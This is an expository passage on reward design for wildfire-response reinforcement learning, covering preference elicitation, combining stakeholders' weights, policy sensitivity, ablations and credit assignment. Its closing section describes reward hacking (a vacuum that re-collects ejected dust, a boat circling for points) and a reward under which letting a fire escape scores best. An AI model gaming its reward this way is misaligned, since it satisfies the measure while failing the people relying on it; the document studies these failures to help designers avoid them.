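Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, point out that supplying the weights effectively reduces the problem to a single objective. They leave the weights out and allow four answers when two incidents are compared: the first is better, the second is better, the two are equally good, or they are incomparable because each is better in some respect. They keep the "incomparable" cases because these show where the objectives conflict, although designers commonly discard them as failures to decide.

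Their model gives each answer a score. With two objectives, let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the first incident's lead on each.

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | $(\delta_1 + \delta_2)/2$ |
| Second is better | $-(\delta_1 + \delta_2)/2$ |
| Equally good | $\alpha$ |
| Incomparable | $\gamma\,\lvert\delta_1 - \delta_2\rvert/\sqrt{2} + \beta$ |

The probability of an answer is $e$ raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all four answers. The constants describe how readily this person calls things equal ($\alpha$) or incomparable ($\beta$ and $\gamma$).

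In an invented example, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$, and each hour and each square km counts as one point. Plan F is 4 points better than plan P on time but 2.5 points worse on land, and the model gives "incomparable" a probability of 95%. Compared with a plan that takes 10 hours and loses 5.5 square km, F is better on both objectives, and the model gives "F is better" a probability of 82%.

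The extra answer makes fitting harder. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, the fitting problem is not convex for any model that behaves sensibly in the clear cases. A program that improves the fit in small steps can therefore get stuck before it reaches the best fit.

An answer of "incomparable" also leaves the trade-off unsettled, but it can help a designer decide which pairs of outcomes to discuss with the user in more detail, using house counts and maps, before training a policy for real use.

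### Marking a map

Priorities about places are often easier to draw than to describe. *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments* (Ray, Pandey and Ahmed, 2026) presents an interface for directing a search-and-rescue drone. The operator can mark points to visit or avoid, sketch an area and attach an instruction such as "go north of" or "don't go inside", and flag features that matter, such as trails.

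From these inputs, the program infers a reward for every cell of the map:

$$r = \theta\cdot\phi + \Delta\cdot\psi.$$

The numbers in $\phi$ measure how close the cell is to six kinds of feature: roads, trails, structures, streams and similar channels, water bodies, and tree cover. Those in $\psi$ measure how well the cell fits each of the operator's instructions. The program starts with a guess for the weights $\theta$ and $\Delta$, using 0 for each ordinary feature, 1.5 for each instruction and 6 for anything the operator has flagged, then adjusts them to fit the marked points.

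The probability that a marked point is one to visit rather than avoid follows the same curve as in the comparison model, with an allowance for mistakes:

$$P(\text{visit}) = 0.9\,\sigma(r) + 0.1\,\big(1 - \sigma(r)\big), \qquad \sigma(r) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-r}}.$$

However low the reward, this probability never falls below 10%, which limits how much a single misplaced mark can distort the weights.

Ten public-safety experts, with a median of 13.5 years' experience, used the interface to plan a search for a missing backpacker in 39 square km of Colorado wilderness. Ray and colleagues compared the result with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from routes the operator draws. Using marked points required less than 2% as much data as using routes, and the calculation took 1.7 seconds instead of 14.

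The gain in accuracy was much less clear. When the experts chose between pairs of prepared routes, the reward inferred from the marks matched 57% of their choices, compared with 49% for the reward inferred from drawn routes. With ten experts, that difference could easily be due to chance. Three of the five accuracy measures showed no significant difference.

The largest improvement was in predicting how the experts rated 21 locations, where the error was 0.025 instead of 0.062. But this measure divides each squared error by the method's estimate of its uncertainty, so a method can improve its score just by reporting more uncertainty.

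The experts also used the interface very differently. One placed 190 points and another placed six. A third expert revised the inputs 17 times and still considered starting over. Some wanted peaks and ridges to count, but the program's map data didn't include them, so no choice of weights could account for them.

In this program, drawing a no-fly area adds a heavily weighted instruction to stay outside it, which a large enough reward inside the area could outweigh. An operator who draws one probably expects a hard constraint.

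A fire service could use the same approach to produce a weight map of the kind described earlier. The marks would show that a town matters more than a ridge, but the designer would still have to ask how many hours of delay the town is worth.

### Choosing among policies as they train

A user can also steer the search for a policy. *Learning a Policy from User Preferences* (Zeng, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes a program that trains several policies with different weights and shows the user those that no other policy dominates. The user picks a favourite. The program sets a minimum slightly below the favourite's result on each objective, continues training only the policies that meet every minimum, and then prompts the user to choose again.

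If the favourite's return on an objective is $z$, the floor is

$$z - \delta\sqrt{|z|},$$

where $\delta$ controls the margin. Suppose the user picks plan C and $\delta$ is 0.5. The floors then allow up to 9.4 hours and 2.7 square km, which excludes both F and P from further training, though the user can return to an earlier policy later. The margin depends on the units, because it uses a square root. If the designer had recorded time in minutes, the limit would be 8.2 hours.

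Each round takes little effort from the user, but there may be many rounds, and Zeng notes the risk of fatigue. The experiments avoided that risk by using three artificial users, each with a fixed weighted sum of the objectives, on two standard control tasks: driving a car up a hill and making a simulated robot run. The interactive search could reach a preferred policy sooner than ordinary multi-objective training when the artificial user favoured one objective. It could also get stuck near a mediocre policy after ruling out the route to a better one. Real users might do worse because they tire, or better because they can change their minds.

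This method is also hard for an emergency service to use, because training can take hours or days and a duty officer can't keep coming back to it. Zeng describes an alternative in which the program first trains the full set of policies and the user then narrows it down over a few rounds. This takes more computing but much less of the user's time, which is usually scarcer.

### Describing the goals in words

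A language model can turn a plain description of the goals into a reward written as code. The designer gives the model the description and a list of the quantities that the simulator reports, then trains a policy on the resulting reward. If the behaviour looks wrong, the user says so and the model revises the code. The user only has to write a paragraph and give an opinion of the results.

But a paragraph of text rarely specifies how much weight each goal should get relative to the others, so the language model has to choose the weights. For example, one reasonable translation of "contain the fire quickly, but keep it out of the town" subtracts 1 point per hour and 5 points per square km of town burnt. Plan P then loses 12.5 points and plan F loses 21, so P scores higher. Another reasonable translation subtracts 1 point per hour and 20 points if the fire enters the town at all, which favours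 F, as an earlier table showed. Neither version contains a programming error, and a user who doesn't read code couldn't tell which one the designer had used.

Ray and colleagues argue more broadly that a generative model is unlikely to act reliably on the mixed, uncertain information in a real search without supervision, and that a competent operator would have to review its plan anyway. They don't test this claim, and better models may weaken it. But even a much better model couldn't recover how much of one goal the user would give up for another if the user never expressed it.

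A designer can reduce the problem by having the model generate several translations and finding two outcomes that the translations rank differently. The user then picks the better outcome, as in the comparison method. One choice can rule out several translations, and the user doesn't have to read the code.

### Finding groups with different priorities

All these methods assume one user with one set of priorities. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) try to recover several sets from one population. They assume that people broadly agree on what each value means but differ in how much it matters to them. Their program fits one reward vector for everyone and a separate set of weights for each group. It repeatedly assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict that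 person's answers, then refits the rewards and weights.

One of the two test tasks is set in a burning building. At each step, a firefighter can evacuate occupants, contain the fire, attack it aggressively, prepare equipment or gather information. The two objectives are *professionalism* (following best practice) and *proximity* (saving lives above all else). Evacuating someone normally earns 1 point for proximity however severe the fire is, but at most 0.2 points for professionalism in the most severe fires. Gathering information for the first time earns 1 point for professionalism and loses 0.5 points for proximity.

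There were 15 simulated people, three for each of five sets of weights. From each pair of attempts at the task, they chose the more professional one, the one that showed more proximity and the one they preferred overall. The program found four or five groups, depending on the run. The group weights correctly predicted 96.8% of overall preferences in new comparisons. An earlier version of the method by Mu and colleagues, adapted to form groups, predicted 92.2% and usually found only two.

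A simpler version of the program, which used only comparisons collected before training, still predicted 91.5% of preferences, but the policies trained on its reward were useless. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measured each set of policies by its *hypervolume*, the area of outcomes that the policies match or beat. The hypervolume was 0 for policies trained on the simpler version's reward, 39.0 for the full method and 40.5 for training on the true reward. A reward can therefore predict people's answers well and still train a bad policy, because training leads to situations that the recorded attempts didn't cover.

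The full method avoids this by asking more questions as the policy learns. The published settings imply 400 rounds, in each of which 11 people each judge 300 pairs of attempts. That is about 1.3 million judgements, or 88,000 per person. No fire department could supply that many, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that real applications would need fewer questions.

They also caution that two groups with distinct preferences sometimes end up with the same policy. In the earlier arithmetic, for example, weights of 2 and 20 both lead to plan P. The number of groups can therefore overstate how much people disagree about what to do. The weights are still worth keeping separate, because a new plan or a more realistic simulator could move the switching point to a value between them.

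The assumption of shared meanings may not hold for wildfire. The fire managers Franz interviewed had different ideas of a successful fire, so they would disagree about the reward vector itself, even before setting its weights.

### When users disagree

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues train a separate policy for each group. That works well for two counties that each fight their own fires, but it doesn't help when both groups live near the same fire, because the aircraft can follow only one policy at a time. Somebody then has to choose between the policies or combine the groups' priorities.

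Averaging the weights is the easiest way to combine them, but the result can depend on how the designer phrases the question. Suppose a timber company would accept half an hour of delay to save one square km of protected zone, and a town council would accept three hours. The average is 1.75 hours per square km, which selects plan P. The designer could equally well have asked how many square km each would give up to save an hour. The answers would be 2 and 0.33, which average 1.17. That converts to 0.86 hours per square km, which selects plan F.

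Averaging also rewards exaggeration, because a council that expects its answer to be averaged can claim 30 hours instead of three to pull the result up. With an odd number of users and a single weight, the median gives the same result whichever way the designer phrases the question, and a user already above the median can't raise it by claiming more. But the median ignores how strongly the minority feels.

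Plan C is the obvious compromise between the company and the council, but no average or median of weights can select it, because plans would still be scored by a weighted sum. The table shows how much each party gains from a plan over the plan it likes least, converted to hours at its own exchange rate.

| | Company's gain | Council's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan F | 2.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan C | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
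| Plan P | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |

Choosing the plan with the largest product is a standard rule in bargaining theory, and here it selects C. Changing either user's units multiplies a whole column by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking. But the result depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the agency would then use plan F, the company has no reason to accept C.

Negotiators can also invent options that weren't in the table. The council might accept plan F once the town is empty, or the company might accept plan P if crews move its equipment first. No formula for combining weights would produce these options. But negotiation takes time, so it has to happen before the fire, and the party with more staff and lawyers may get its way. Negotiation is probably worth the trouble for the few weights that change which plan is chosen, while a median is good enough for the rest.

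## How the learned policy changes when the reward changes

The arithmetic for plans F and P implies that a policy will stay the same over a wide range of weights and then switch completely at a weight of 1.6. Four experiments offer some evidence on whether trained policies behave this way. One is about choosing which lightning fires to fight, two are about firefighting on small grids, and one is about drones that only watch fires. None of them varies the weight between containment time and a protected zone, so they offer only indirect evidence on that conflict.

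### One forest, four sets of interests

McGregor, Houtman and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Optimization of Wildfire Suppression Policies with SMAC*, simulated 100 years of lightning fires in part of the Deschutes National Forest in Oregon. For each new fire, the policy decides whether to suppress it or let it burn. The reward can include five components:

- the cost of suppression, which grows with the fire's size and duration and is zero if nobody fights it
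- the value of the timber harvested
- ecology, which loses points as the vegetation departs from an official restoration target
- air quality, which loses points for every smoky day
- recreation, which loses points as the forest departs from the old, widely spaced ponderosa pines that hikers and campers prefer.

The policy is a decision tree, which is much easier for a forest manager to read than a neural network. Its branches depend on whether rain or snow will probably end the fire within eight days, how much fuel has built up across the landscape, how dry the conditions are, and whether the date is near the start or end of the fire season. The eight-day cutoff is fixed, but the other tests use 14 adjustable thresholds, because the threshold for each test can depend on the results of earlier ones.

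Simulating one century can take up to seven hours, far too long for a meeting where timber companies and home owners try out different rewards. McGregor and colleagues therefore built a fast substitute that joins pieces of centuries already simulated under 360 other policies. A search program called SMAC then looked for good thresholds. In each round it tried ten sets of thresholds, five that looked promising from earlier results and five chosen at random, and scored each set on 30 substitute centuries. SMAC searches over policies directly instead of learning step by step as in the first section, but the reward has the same role in both methods.

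They ran the search for four rewards, each a rough sketch of one group's interests.

| Group | What its reward counts | Best policy found |
|---|---|---|
| Home owners | Air quality and recreation | Suppresses about 80% of fires |
| Timber companies | Harvest and suppression cost | Lets most fires burn |
| "Politics" | Public outcomes including ecology, but not suppression cost | Lets most fires burn |
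| Composite | All five components, added without weights | Lets most fires burn |

The homeowners' two goals conflict. Suppressing a fire cuts the smoke, but an occasional mild fire clears the undergrowth and leaves the big pines standing. The best policy found suppresses most fires and lets the rest burn.

The politics policy lets fires burn for the sake of ecology, because the forest starts with more vegetation than the restoration target and fire removes some of it. McGregor and colleagues attribute the timber policy to larger harvests, which often follow a fire in their simulator because of how its harvest scheduler responds to the size, age and species of the trees. But the timber reward also subtracts suppression costs, and letting a fire burn avoids them, so cost alone could produce much the same policy. A run that rewarded only harvest would have helped separate the two explanations.

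McGregor and colleagues conclude that timber and political interests largely coincide, which seems too strong. The two groups get similar policies from this forest under these harvest rules, but for different reasons, so the agreement could end if the forest or the rules changed. New limits on logging after fires would weaken the timber companies' reason to let fires burn, but not the ecological reason. The ecological reason would be weaker in a forest that had already reached the restoration target. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also found that groups with different weights sometimes get the same policy.

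Adding dollars, smoky days and squared differences in vegetation implies exchange rates between them, even though the composite reward is "unweighted". The four equal weights in the Palisades score did the same. At the rates used in the composite reward, smoke had too little influence to change the default. A high enough penalty per smoky day would move the composite policy towards the home owners' policy, but McGregor and colleagues did not look for the penalty at which this happens.

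They then ran each policy at least 50 times on the full simulator. The fast substitute had overestimated all the returns, as usually happens when a search picks the highest of many noisy estimates, but every estimate fell within the middle half of the full simulator's results. Only the home owners' policy was clearly better than the alternatives on its own reward. For the other three rewards, 50 simulated centuries were too few to tell which policy was best. Those three policies all let most fires burn, so they would be hard to tell apart in any noisy test. The solid finding is that home owners' goals call for a different policy than the other three rewards do.

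Neither the tree nor the home owners' reward depends on where a fire is. The reward includes smoke and scenery but not burnt houses, and the tree doesn't test the distance to a town. Adding a penalty for burnt houses could make the policy suppress more fires in general, but the policy still couldn't treat fires near houses differently.

### Why small changes can flip a policy

According to McGregor and colleagues, when the reward has only one component, the best policy is usually to suppress every fire or to let every fire burn. When the reward has several components, the best policy is usually one of those defaults with exceptions.

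Suppose, in an invented example, that suppressing a fire prevents some smoky days but gives up the benefit of a mild burn. Each fire then has a break-even weight on smoke, above which suppression is the better choice. If the reward includes only smoke, nothing counts against suppression, so the policy suppresses every fire. Now suppose the reward also includes the benefit of burning, and five fires have break-even weights of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 4.

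| Weight on smoke | Share of fires suppressed |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0% |
| 1.2 | 80% |
| 3.9 | 80% |
| 4.1 | 100% |

Raising the weight from 0.7 to 1.2 changes the decision for four fires out of five, while raising it further to 3.9 changes no decisions. Each decision flips abruptly, but the share of decisions that have flipped can rise gradually if the break-even weights are spread out. A policy that makes hundreds of small decisions may therefore respond more smoothly than one that chooses between two overall plans, like F and P. In a real forest, the break-even weights also depend on one another, because each fire that burns leaves less fuel for the next.

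*The Policy Cliff* (2025), which is about training language models, contains a general proof of such jumps. The proof starts with two equally good actions and adds a tiny amount to the reward for one of them. That action becomes the only best choice, however small the addition. A policy that splits its choices evenly between tied actions still jumps from choosing the favoured action 50% of the time to choosing it 100% of the time.

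The best achievable return does not jump at the weight where the best plan changes, so the change is easy to miss. At a weight of 1.59, plan F is best, with a return of −10.77. At 1.61, plan P is best, with a return of −10.805. A designer who watched only the total return would see almost no difference, although under plan P the fire burns four hours longer and the zone loses 2.5 square km less.

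A change in the simulator can change the learned policy, just as a change in the reward can. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives the example of an agent on a treadmill. A slight increase in the treadmill's speed doesn't change the best policy if the agent can run much faster than the treadmill, but changes it completely if the agent is only barely faster. Similarly, a slightly stronger wind could completely change a firefighting policy that can only just hold a line in time.

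These results describe the best possible policy. Training may find a worse one, so a real policy can change with the weights in ways the theory doesn't predict. *Fair-Aurora* (2026) reports an example from computer networks, where a learned policy controls how fast one stream of data is sent over a shared link. The reward included a penalty for taking more than a fair share of the link. As the weight on that penalty increased from 0.5 to 2, the fairness score improved steadily from 0.806 to 0.876, but at a weight of 5 it fell to 0.638.

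The likely explanation in *Fair-Aurora* involves the start of each test, when the learned stream has the link to itself for 50 steps and no penalty applies. The policy trained with the heaviest penalty may have learned to speed up during those steps and then hold its position. The experiment tested no penalty weights between 2 and 5, so fairness could have fallen suddenly or gradually. A designer who saw fairness improve up to a weight of 2 and assumed that more weight would improve it further would have been wrong.

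Intermediate averages can also be misleading. *EpidemiOptim* (2020), a toolbox for testing epidemic controls, varies the weight between deaths and economic cost. Most of the policies that average between 1,000 and 50,000 deaths lead to either few deaths or many in any given run, so almost no single run is close to the average. The same was true of the earlier policy that had one disaster in twenty fires. Changing the weight may therefore change how often disaster happens rather than how bad a typical epidemic is.

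### Seven rewards for two drones

In a class project at Stanford University in 2025, three students kept the task fixed and changed the reward. Two drones fly over a 12 by 12 grid of trees, where a two-by-two block is already on fire. At each step, a drone moves one cell or stays put. A healthy tree with one burning neighbour has a 20% chance of catching fire. A burning tree has a 1% chance per step of burning out, or 91% if a drone is above it. Trees that the drones put out also count as burnt, so the best possible result is four burnt trees.

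The students built seven rewards from four terms: a penalty for each tree on fire, a penalty for each cell of distance to the nearest edge of the fire, a bonus for each tree extinguished, and a small penalty for staying still. They trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which was also used for the Palisades policy, and with a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to predict the return from each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. The figures below are averages over ten test fires, each lasting at most 100 steps.

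| Terms in the reward, with weights | PPO: burnt | PPO: still burning | DQN: burnt | DQN: still burning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees on fire | 5.0 | 0 | 13.8 | 21.9 |
| Distance | 7.1 | 0.6 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Extinguishing | 12.0 | 7.3 | 11.9 | 18.4 |
| Trees on fire 0.8, extinguishing 1.2 | 11.8 | 6.2 | 14.8 | 20.1 |
| Trees on fire 1.0, staying still 0.3 | 4.7 | 0 | 13.2 | 21.3 |
| Distance 0.6, extinguishing 1.0, staying still 0.1 | 4.8 | 0 | 10.4 | 1.9 |
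| Trees on fire 0.3, distance 0.5, extinguishing 1.0, staying still 0.2 | 4.8 | 0 | 8.9 | 6.1 |

A simple rule that sent each drone towards the nearest edge of the fire left 4.7 trees burnt and none still burning. The best PPO policies were about as good, but no trained policy beat it.

One possible explanation for the poor result with the extinguishing bonus is that the policy learned to keep the fire going. Putting out the first four trees immediately earns 4 points, but letting the fire spread creates more trees to extinguish for points.

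The mixtures don't fit this explanation. The reward that combines distance, extinguishing and a penalty for staying still doesn't directly penalize a larger fire. A drone could stay near the edge and keep collecting bonuses as the fire spread, yet the PPO policy put the fire out with only 4.8 trees burnt. The reward that combines trees on fire with extinguishing gives much less reason to prolong the fire. The drone loses 0.8 points per step for each burning tree and gains 1.2 for putting one out, so it loses more on a tree that burns for two steps than it can gain by extinguishing it. Yet the policy trained with this reward left 11.8 trees burnt.

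The policy trained only on extinguishing also put out too few trees to have learned the trick. The 12.0 burnt trees include every tree the drones extinguished and any that burned out naturally. Two drones could have extinguished many more in 100 steps with a growing fire. In the same comparison, drones that moved at random left 14.3 trees burnt and 7.9 still burning, so the trained policy had learned little.

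A lack of early feedback is a better explanation for at least part of the pattern. The extinguishing bonus is zero until a drone happens to fly over a burning tree, whereas the distance penalty, which is a learning aid rather than a goal in the terms used earlier, changes with almost every move. The DQN results fit this explanation well, since policies trained with the three rewards that include a distance term left between 1.9 and 7.0 trees burning, while those trained with the four that don't left between 18.4 and 21.9.

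PPO, however, did well with the fire count alone, so it didn't need the distance term. Oddly, adding the extinguishing bonus to the fire count raised the number of burnt trees from 5.0 to 11.8. The bonus may have misdirected the policy early in training, or that training run may have gone badly. The students report no repeated runs that would show which explanation is right. The comparison also doesn't show that the bonus is safe, because a policy with more training might still learn that a larger fire earns more reward.

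Ten test fires are also too few to measure small differences reliably. The students tested the random drones again for each of the seven rewards, and although the reward can't affect random moves, the drones' averages ranged from 14.2 to 18.7 burnt trees and from 7.9 to 13.8 burning ones. The difference between 4.7 and 5.0 in the table is therefore too small to interpret, but the gap between 5 and 12 is probably real for those particular policies.

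On the small grid, drones trained on different rewards also behaved differently at times, despite their similar scores. When the fire spread beyond its starting point, drones trained on the four-part reward sometimes moved to the newly burning trees, while those trained on a reward for distance, extinguishing and staying still sometimes flew the wrong way. Most fires ended before this difference affected the scores.

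The students then tried two of the rewards on a 17 by 17 grid. When the fire always started in the centre, 9.1 trees burnt under the PPO policy trained on the fire count, compared with 11.5 under the one trained on the four-part reward. The order reversed when the fire started at a random point, with 16.1 trees burnt for the fire count and 9.7 for the four-part reward. Fewer than seven burnt under the simple rule in both cases. A ranking of rewards from one small map can therefore change with the map or the starting point.

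The choice of algorithm mattered as much as the reward. With the fire-count reward, the policy trained with PPO put out every fire, while the one trained with DQN left almost 22 trees burning. A designer who changed the algorithm and the reward at the same time could easily attribute the difference in results to the wrong one.

### Removing one term at a time

A reward built by trial and error may contain terms that don't affect the learned policy. An *ablation study* tests for them by removing each term in turn and retraining.

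Chandra and Ng (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Exploration in Wildfire Response*, compared a ten-part reward for two fire-monitoring drones with ten versions that each lacked one term. Some terms reward the drones for keeping a good distance from a fire, patrolling along its edge, finding new fires or visiting new places. Others penalise flying near the walls, staying still or using energy. The six scenarios include a single static fire, a line of eight fires and one large central fire. Chandra and Ng measured how many fires the drones saw and how many squares of the map they visited.

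Removing a reward term often had little visible effect. With a single static fire, nearly every version saw about one fire and visited about 180 squares. With the large central fire, every version saw exactly one. Both scenarios contain only one fire, so the count can't rise above one however good the policy is. A term could improve safety or save time without changing that count.

The drones could differ more in the scenario with five scattered fires. The full reward led to an average of 2.5 fires seen, and the best of the ten reduced versions led to 2.2. Chandra and Ng trained only one policy per condition, and one of the 11 would rank first even if the rewards were equally good, so the result may not mean that every term helps. They tested each policy on 500 episodes, which measures that policy precisely but doesn't show whether a second training run with the same reward would do as well.

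A reward term can also have practically no effect because its weight is too small. After rescaling the terms to comparable sizes, Chandra and Ng gave the energy penalty a weight of 0.000001, compared with 1.5 for distance from the fire and 1.2 for exploration. Their program applies a separate energy penalty when it selects actions, so any energy savings probably come from that penalty.

Overlapping terms are harder to judge by removing one at a time. One term rewards a suitable distance from the fire, and another gives a bonus for the ideal distance. If a designer removes either, the other still provides much the same incentive, so both can look useless even when one is essential. The bonus for moving and the penalty for staying still also overlap. Removing terms in pairs would reveal this, but ten terms make 45 pairs, and each pair would need several training runs.

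A more basic problem is that the bar labels are ambiguous, which makes some of the results hard to interpret. According to the description of the method, a bar labelled "Exploration" should show the policy trained without the exploration reward. But in the discussion, the labels refer to the behaviour that was rewarded, and agents rewarded for spatial variety are said to explore more widely. In the scenario with spreading fires, the "Exploration" policy visited 150 squares, 60 more than with the full reward. This could mean either that removing the exploration reward made the drones explore much more or that the reward worked as intended.

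The first reading fits the stated procedure better, and it could be right, since a drone that no longer stops to collect points from nearby squares might travel farther. But the second reading leads to the opposite conclusion, so the result can't guide the choice of reward until Chandra and Ng clarify the labels.

They also conclude that the weights are properly balanced, because the full reward came near the top in every scenario. The full reward usually did well at finding fires, but its 90 squares in the spreading-fire scenario were far below the best result. Removing a term also tests only whether its weight should be zero, not whether it should be halved or doubled.

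### The same goal with different feedback

In the experiments above, changing the reward changed either the goal or the feedback that helped the policy learn. In FLARE, the benchmark with four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft, Moghaddasi changes only the feedback that each crew or aircraft receives during training. The goal is always to reduce the burn score, which is each cell's burning time, capped and averaged over the map.

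With the *shared reward*, all eight agents receive the same reward at each step, based on how much new burning there is across the map, so a crew that does nothing useful gets as much credit as the aircraft that saved a hillside. With the *local reward*, each agent gets credit for the cells it treats on or beside the fire, whether or not the treatment helps.

The third option, which Moghaddasi calls simulator credit, measures each one's contribution by replaying the step:

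1. The program saves the state of the fire, the crews and aircraft, and the random number generator.
2. It runs the next step with everyone's treatments in place.
3. It restores the saved state and runs the same step again without one crew's treatment, using the same random draws.
4. The extra burning in the second run is that crew's credit.

Suppose a hand crew and an aircraft wet the same cell in the same way. Removing either treatment alone changes nothing, so both get zero credit, whereas the local reward would credit both.

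Using the same random draws is essential because the effect of one crew in one step is tiny compared with the random variation in where sparks land. In a test under earlier rules, Moghaddasi found that independent draws made the variance of the credit 934 times larger and turned almost half of the credits negative, even though treating a cell can't increase burning in this simulator.

The fourth option, *learned credit*, avoids replays by training a second network to predict the team's return for each action. An action's credit is its predicted return minus the average predicted return of all the actions available to the agent.

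Moghaddasi trained eight policies with each kind of feedback and tested all of them on the same 30 new fires. The main score for each group is the average of its four middle policies, excluding the two best and two worst.

| Feedback | Burn score | 95% interval | Range over eight policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 26.6% | 26.1–26.9% | 26.1–27.2% |
| Local reward | 24.7% | 24.0–25.8% | 24.0–26.0% |
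| Simulator credit | 20.9% | 19.1–22.8% | 17.4–25.3% |
| Learned credit | 27.0% | 26.6–27.4% | 26.3–27.5% |

The shared reward matches the burn score exactly, yet it produced worse policies than two less direct signals. A reward can therefore describe the user's goal perfectly and still train a policy poorly. A designer who sees a bad policy should consider whether the feedback caused it before changing the weights on the goals.

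This result is stronger than those from the two drone experiments because Moghaddasi repeated the training. The runs were paired by *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices in training, and simulator credit beat the shared reward in all eight pairs. But its lead varied from 0.8 to 9.5 percentage points, so one run per reward could have shown almost no benefit or a large one. The small differences between Chandra and Ng's single policies, such as 2.5 fires against 2.2, could easily be due to chance as well.

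In a later round of training with the same rules and again eight seeds, simulator credit scored 19.3% instead of 20.9%, while the shared reward stayed at 26.6%.

Moghaddasi also retrained the policies after changing two rules. Ground crews now had to carry and refill their water, and firelines could start from burnt ground as well as from the map edge or another line. With both changes, the score was 21.2% for the shared reward, 17.5% for the local reward and 11.3% for simulator credit. The three rewards ranked in the same order as before, but the rule changes alone improved the shared-reward score by more than five points, nearly as much as using simulator credit had in the main comparison. Scores from two simulators with different rules therefore can't be used to tell which reward is better.

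Learned credit failed because the second network misjudged individual actions. In four of the trained policies, its predictions accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the team's return, but the credit it gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large, depending on how many replays Moghaddasi used to check it. Credit is a small difference between two large predictions, so a modest error in either prediction can be larger than the credit itself. The network also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, as it had before any training.

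Four of the eight policies trained on learned credit had stopped responding to training by the end. Two of them had settled on the same fixed action, so their scores were identical on every test fire. Matching scores therefore don't show that two policies' goals agree, because training may have failed in the same way for both. Comparing the policies' actions as well as their scores would distinguish this case from the agreement between the timber and politics policies.

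In tests under the earlier rules, simulator credit beat a hand-written rule in three of five scenarios and lost in the other two, one with three separate fires and one with four crews and four aircraft. The hand-written rule had the advantage of full information about the fire and everyone's position, while each trained agent could observe only its surroundings and a coarse summary of the fire.

Simulator credit also changes which tactics earn a reward. It measures only the burning prevented in the current step, so a crew that digs a fireline well ahead of the flames earns nothing at the time and gets no direct credit when the fire later stops there. On one test fire that Moghaddasi chose in advance, ground crews trained this way mostly attacked the flames with water. They put the fire out at step 69 with a burn score of 4.0%, compared with about 18% under the shared reward.

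That tactic suited a goal that counts every cell equally. To protect a specific zone, such as a town, crews may need to build a line beside it hours before the fire arrives, as the Firehose policy did around its letters. Raising the weight on the town wouldn't help, because crews would still get no immediate credit for that line. Moghaddasi suggests measuring credit over several steps, so that crews would get credit for the spread their lines block later, but has not yet tested this.

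## Rewards that ask for the wrong thing

A bad policy can come from bad training or from a bad reward. A designer can find out which by taking a behaviour the user would have preferred, such as a hand-written rule, and scoring it with the reward function. If it scores higher than the trained policy, training failed to find it. This happened in Firehose, where both hand-written rules beat the trained policies on the basic reward. If the preferred behaviour scores lower, more training won't help, because the reward function ranks the two behaviours in the wrong order.

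Researchers call this mismatch between what the reward function scores and what the user wants *misspecification*. It can lead to *reward hacking*, behaviour that scores highly on the reward function but fails the user's goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) mentions a vacuum cleaner that ejects its dust to collect it again, and a boat in a racing game that circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. The paper distinguishes reward hacking from a *negative side effect*, in which the policy incidentally damages something important that the designer left out of the reward function.

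### Five causes and how they show

| Cause | Wildfire example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted goal | No term for risk to aircrews | A harm the user cares about could double without changing the return |
| Poor proxy | Metres of fireline built | The measured quantity improves, but fires do as much damage as before |
| Wrong relative weights | One square km of scrub counts as much as thousands of deaths | The measurements are right, but the policy gives up a lot of one goal for a little of another |
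| Learning aid that becomes the goal | Points for flying near water | Much of the return comes from a term the user would give nothing up for |
| Badly chosen end of episode | A time cost that stops when the fire escapes | The return rises as episodes get shorter, or the damage arrives just after the last step |

The different causes of a faulty reward need different fixes. Doubling the reward for fireline makes the policy build more of it wherever building is easy. Changing the weights can't protect aircrews if the reward has no term for their safety.

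The last cause is a simulation that ends too soon, which is easy to overlook because every term in the reward can be right. The Belgian epidemic experiment sensibly counted hospital admissions, but the simulation ended before most of the admissions caused by reopening too early would have occurred.

### Letting the fire go

Suppose a reward function subtracts 1 point for every hour a fire burns and 5 points if it escapes, and an escape ends the episode. If containing the fire would take ten more hours, then, ignoring discounting, fighting it loses 10 points and letting it escape loses 5, so the best policy under this reward is to let it escape.

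With only three hours of work left, the same policy would fight. A designer who tested it on easy fires would see nothing wrong.

Raising the escape penalty helps, but it has to rise further than one might expect. If $h$ hours of work have a probability $p$ of containing the fire, and the fire otherwise escapes at the end of them, fighting costs $h + (1-p)E$ on average, where $E$ is the escape penalty. Giving up at once costs $E$. Fighting is better only if

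$$pE > h.$$

The penalty must exceed 20 points for ten hours of work with an even chance of success, and 96 points for 24 hours of work with a one-in-four chance.

A safer design keeps applying the time penalty after the fire escapes. In a 24-hour episode, a fire that escapes at hour 6 would then add 18 penalty points for the remaining hours and 5 for the escape. Fighting it for ten more hours would add 10 points if the effort succeeded and 23 if it failed, so giving up never reduces the penalty.

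A service should abandon some fires, for example when another town needs the crews more. A reward should represent that reason directly, by including the other town, rather than giving only a small penalty when a fire escapes.

The Palisades score avoids the problem in a different way, because an escape costs 1 point, as much as the worst possible damage on all four measures combined. If $D$ is the total damage, between 0 and 1, then

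$$M_{\text{contained}} = 1 - D \ge 0, \qquad M_{\text{escaped}} = 1 - D - 1 = -D \le 0.$$

A fire that crews contain can't score lower than one that escapes, however much damage it does first. The score also has no hourly penalty that a policy could avoid by letting a fire escape. The escape penalty looked absurdly large next to the penalty for deaths, but a much smaller one could have rewarded the policy for letting some fires escape.

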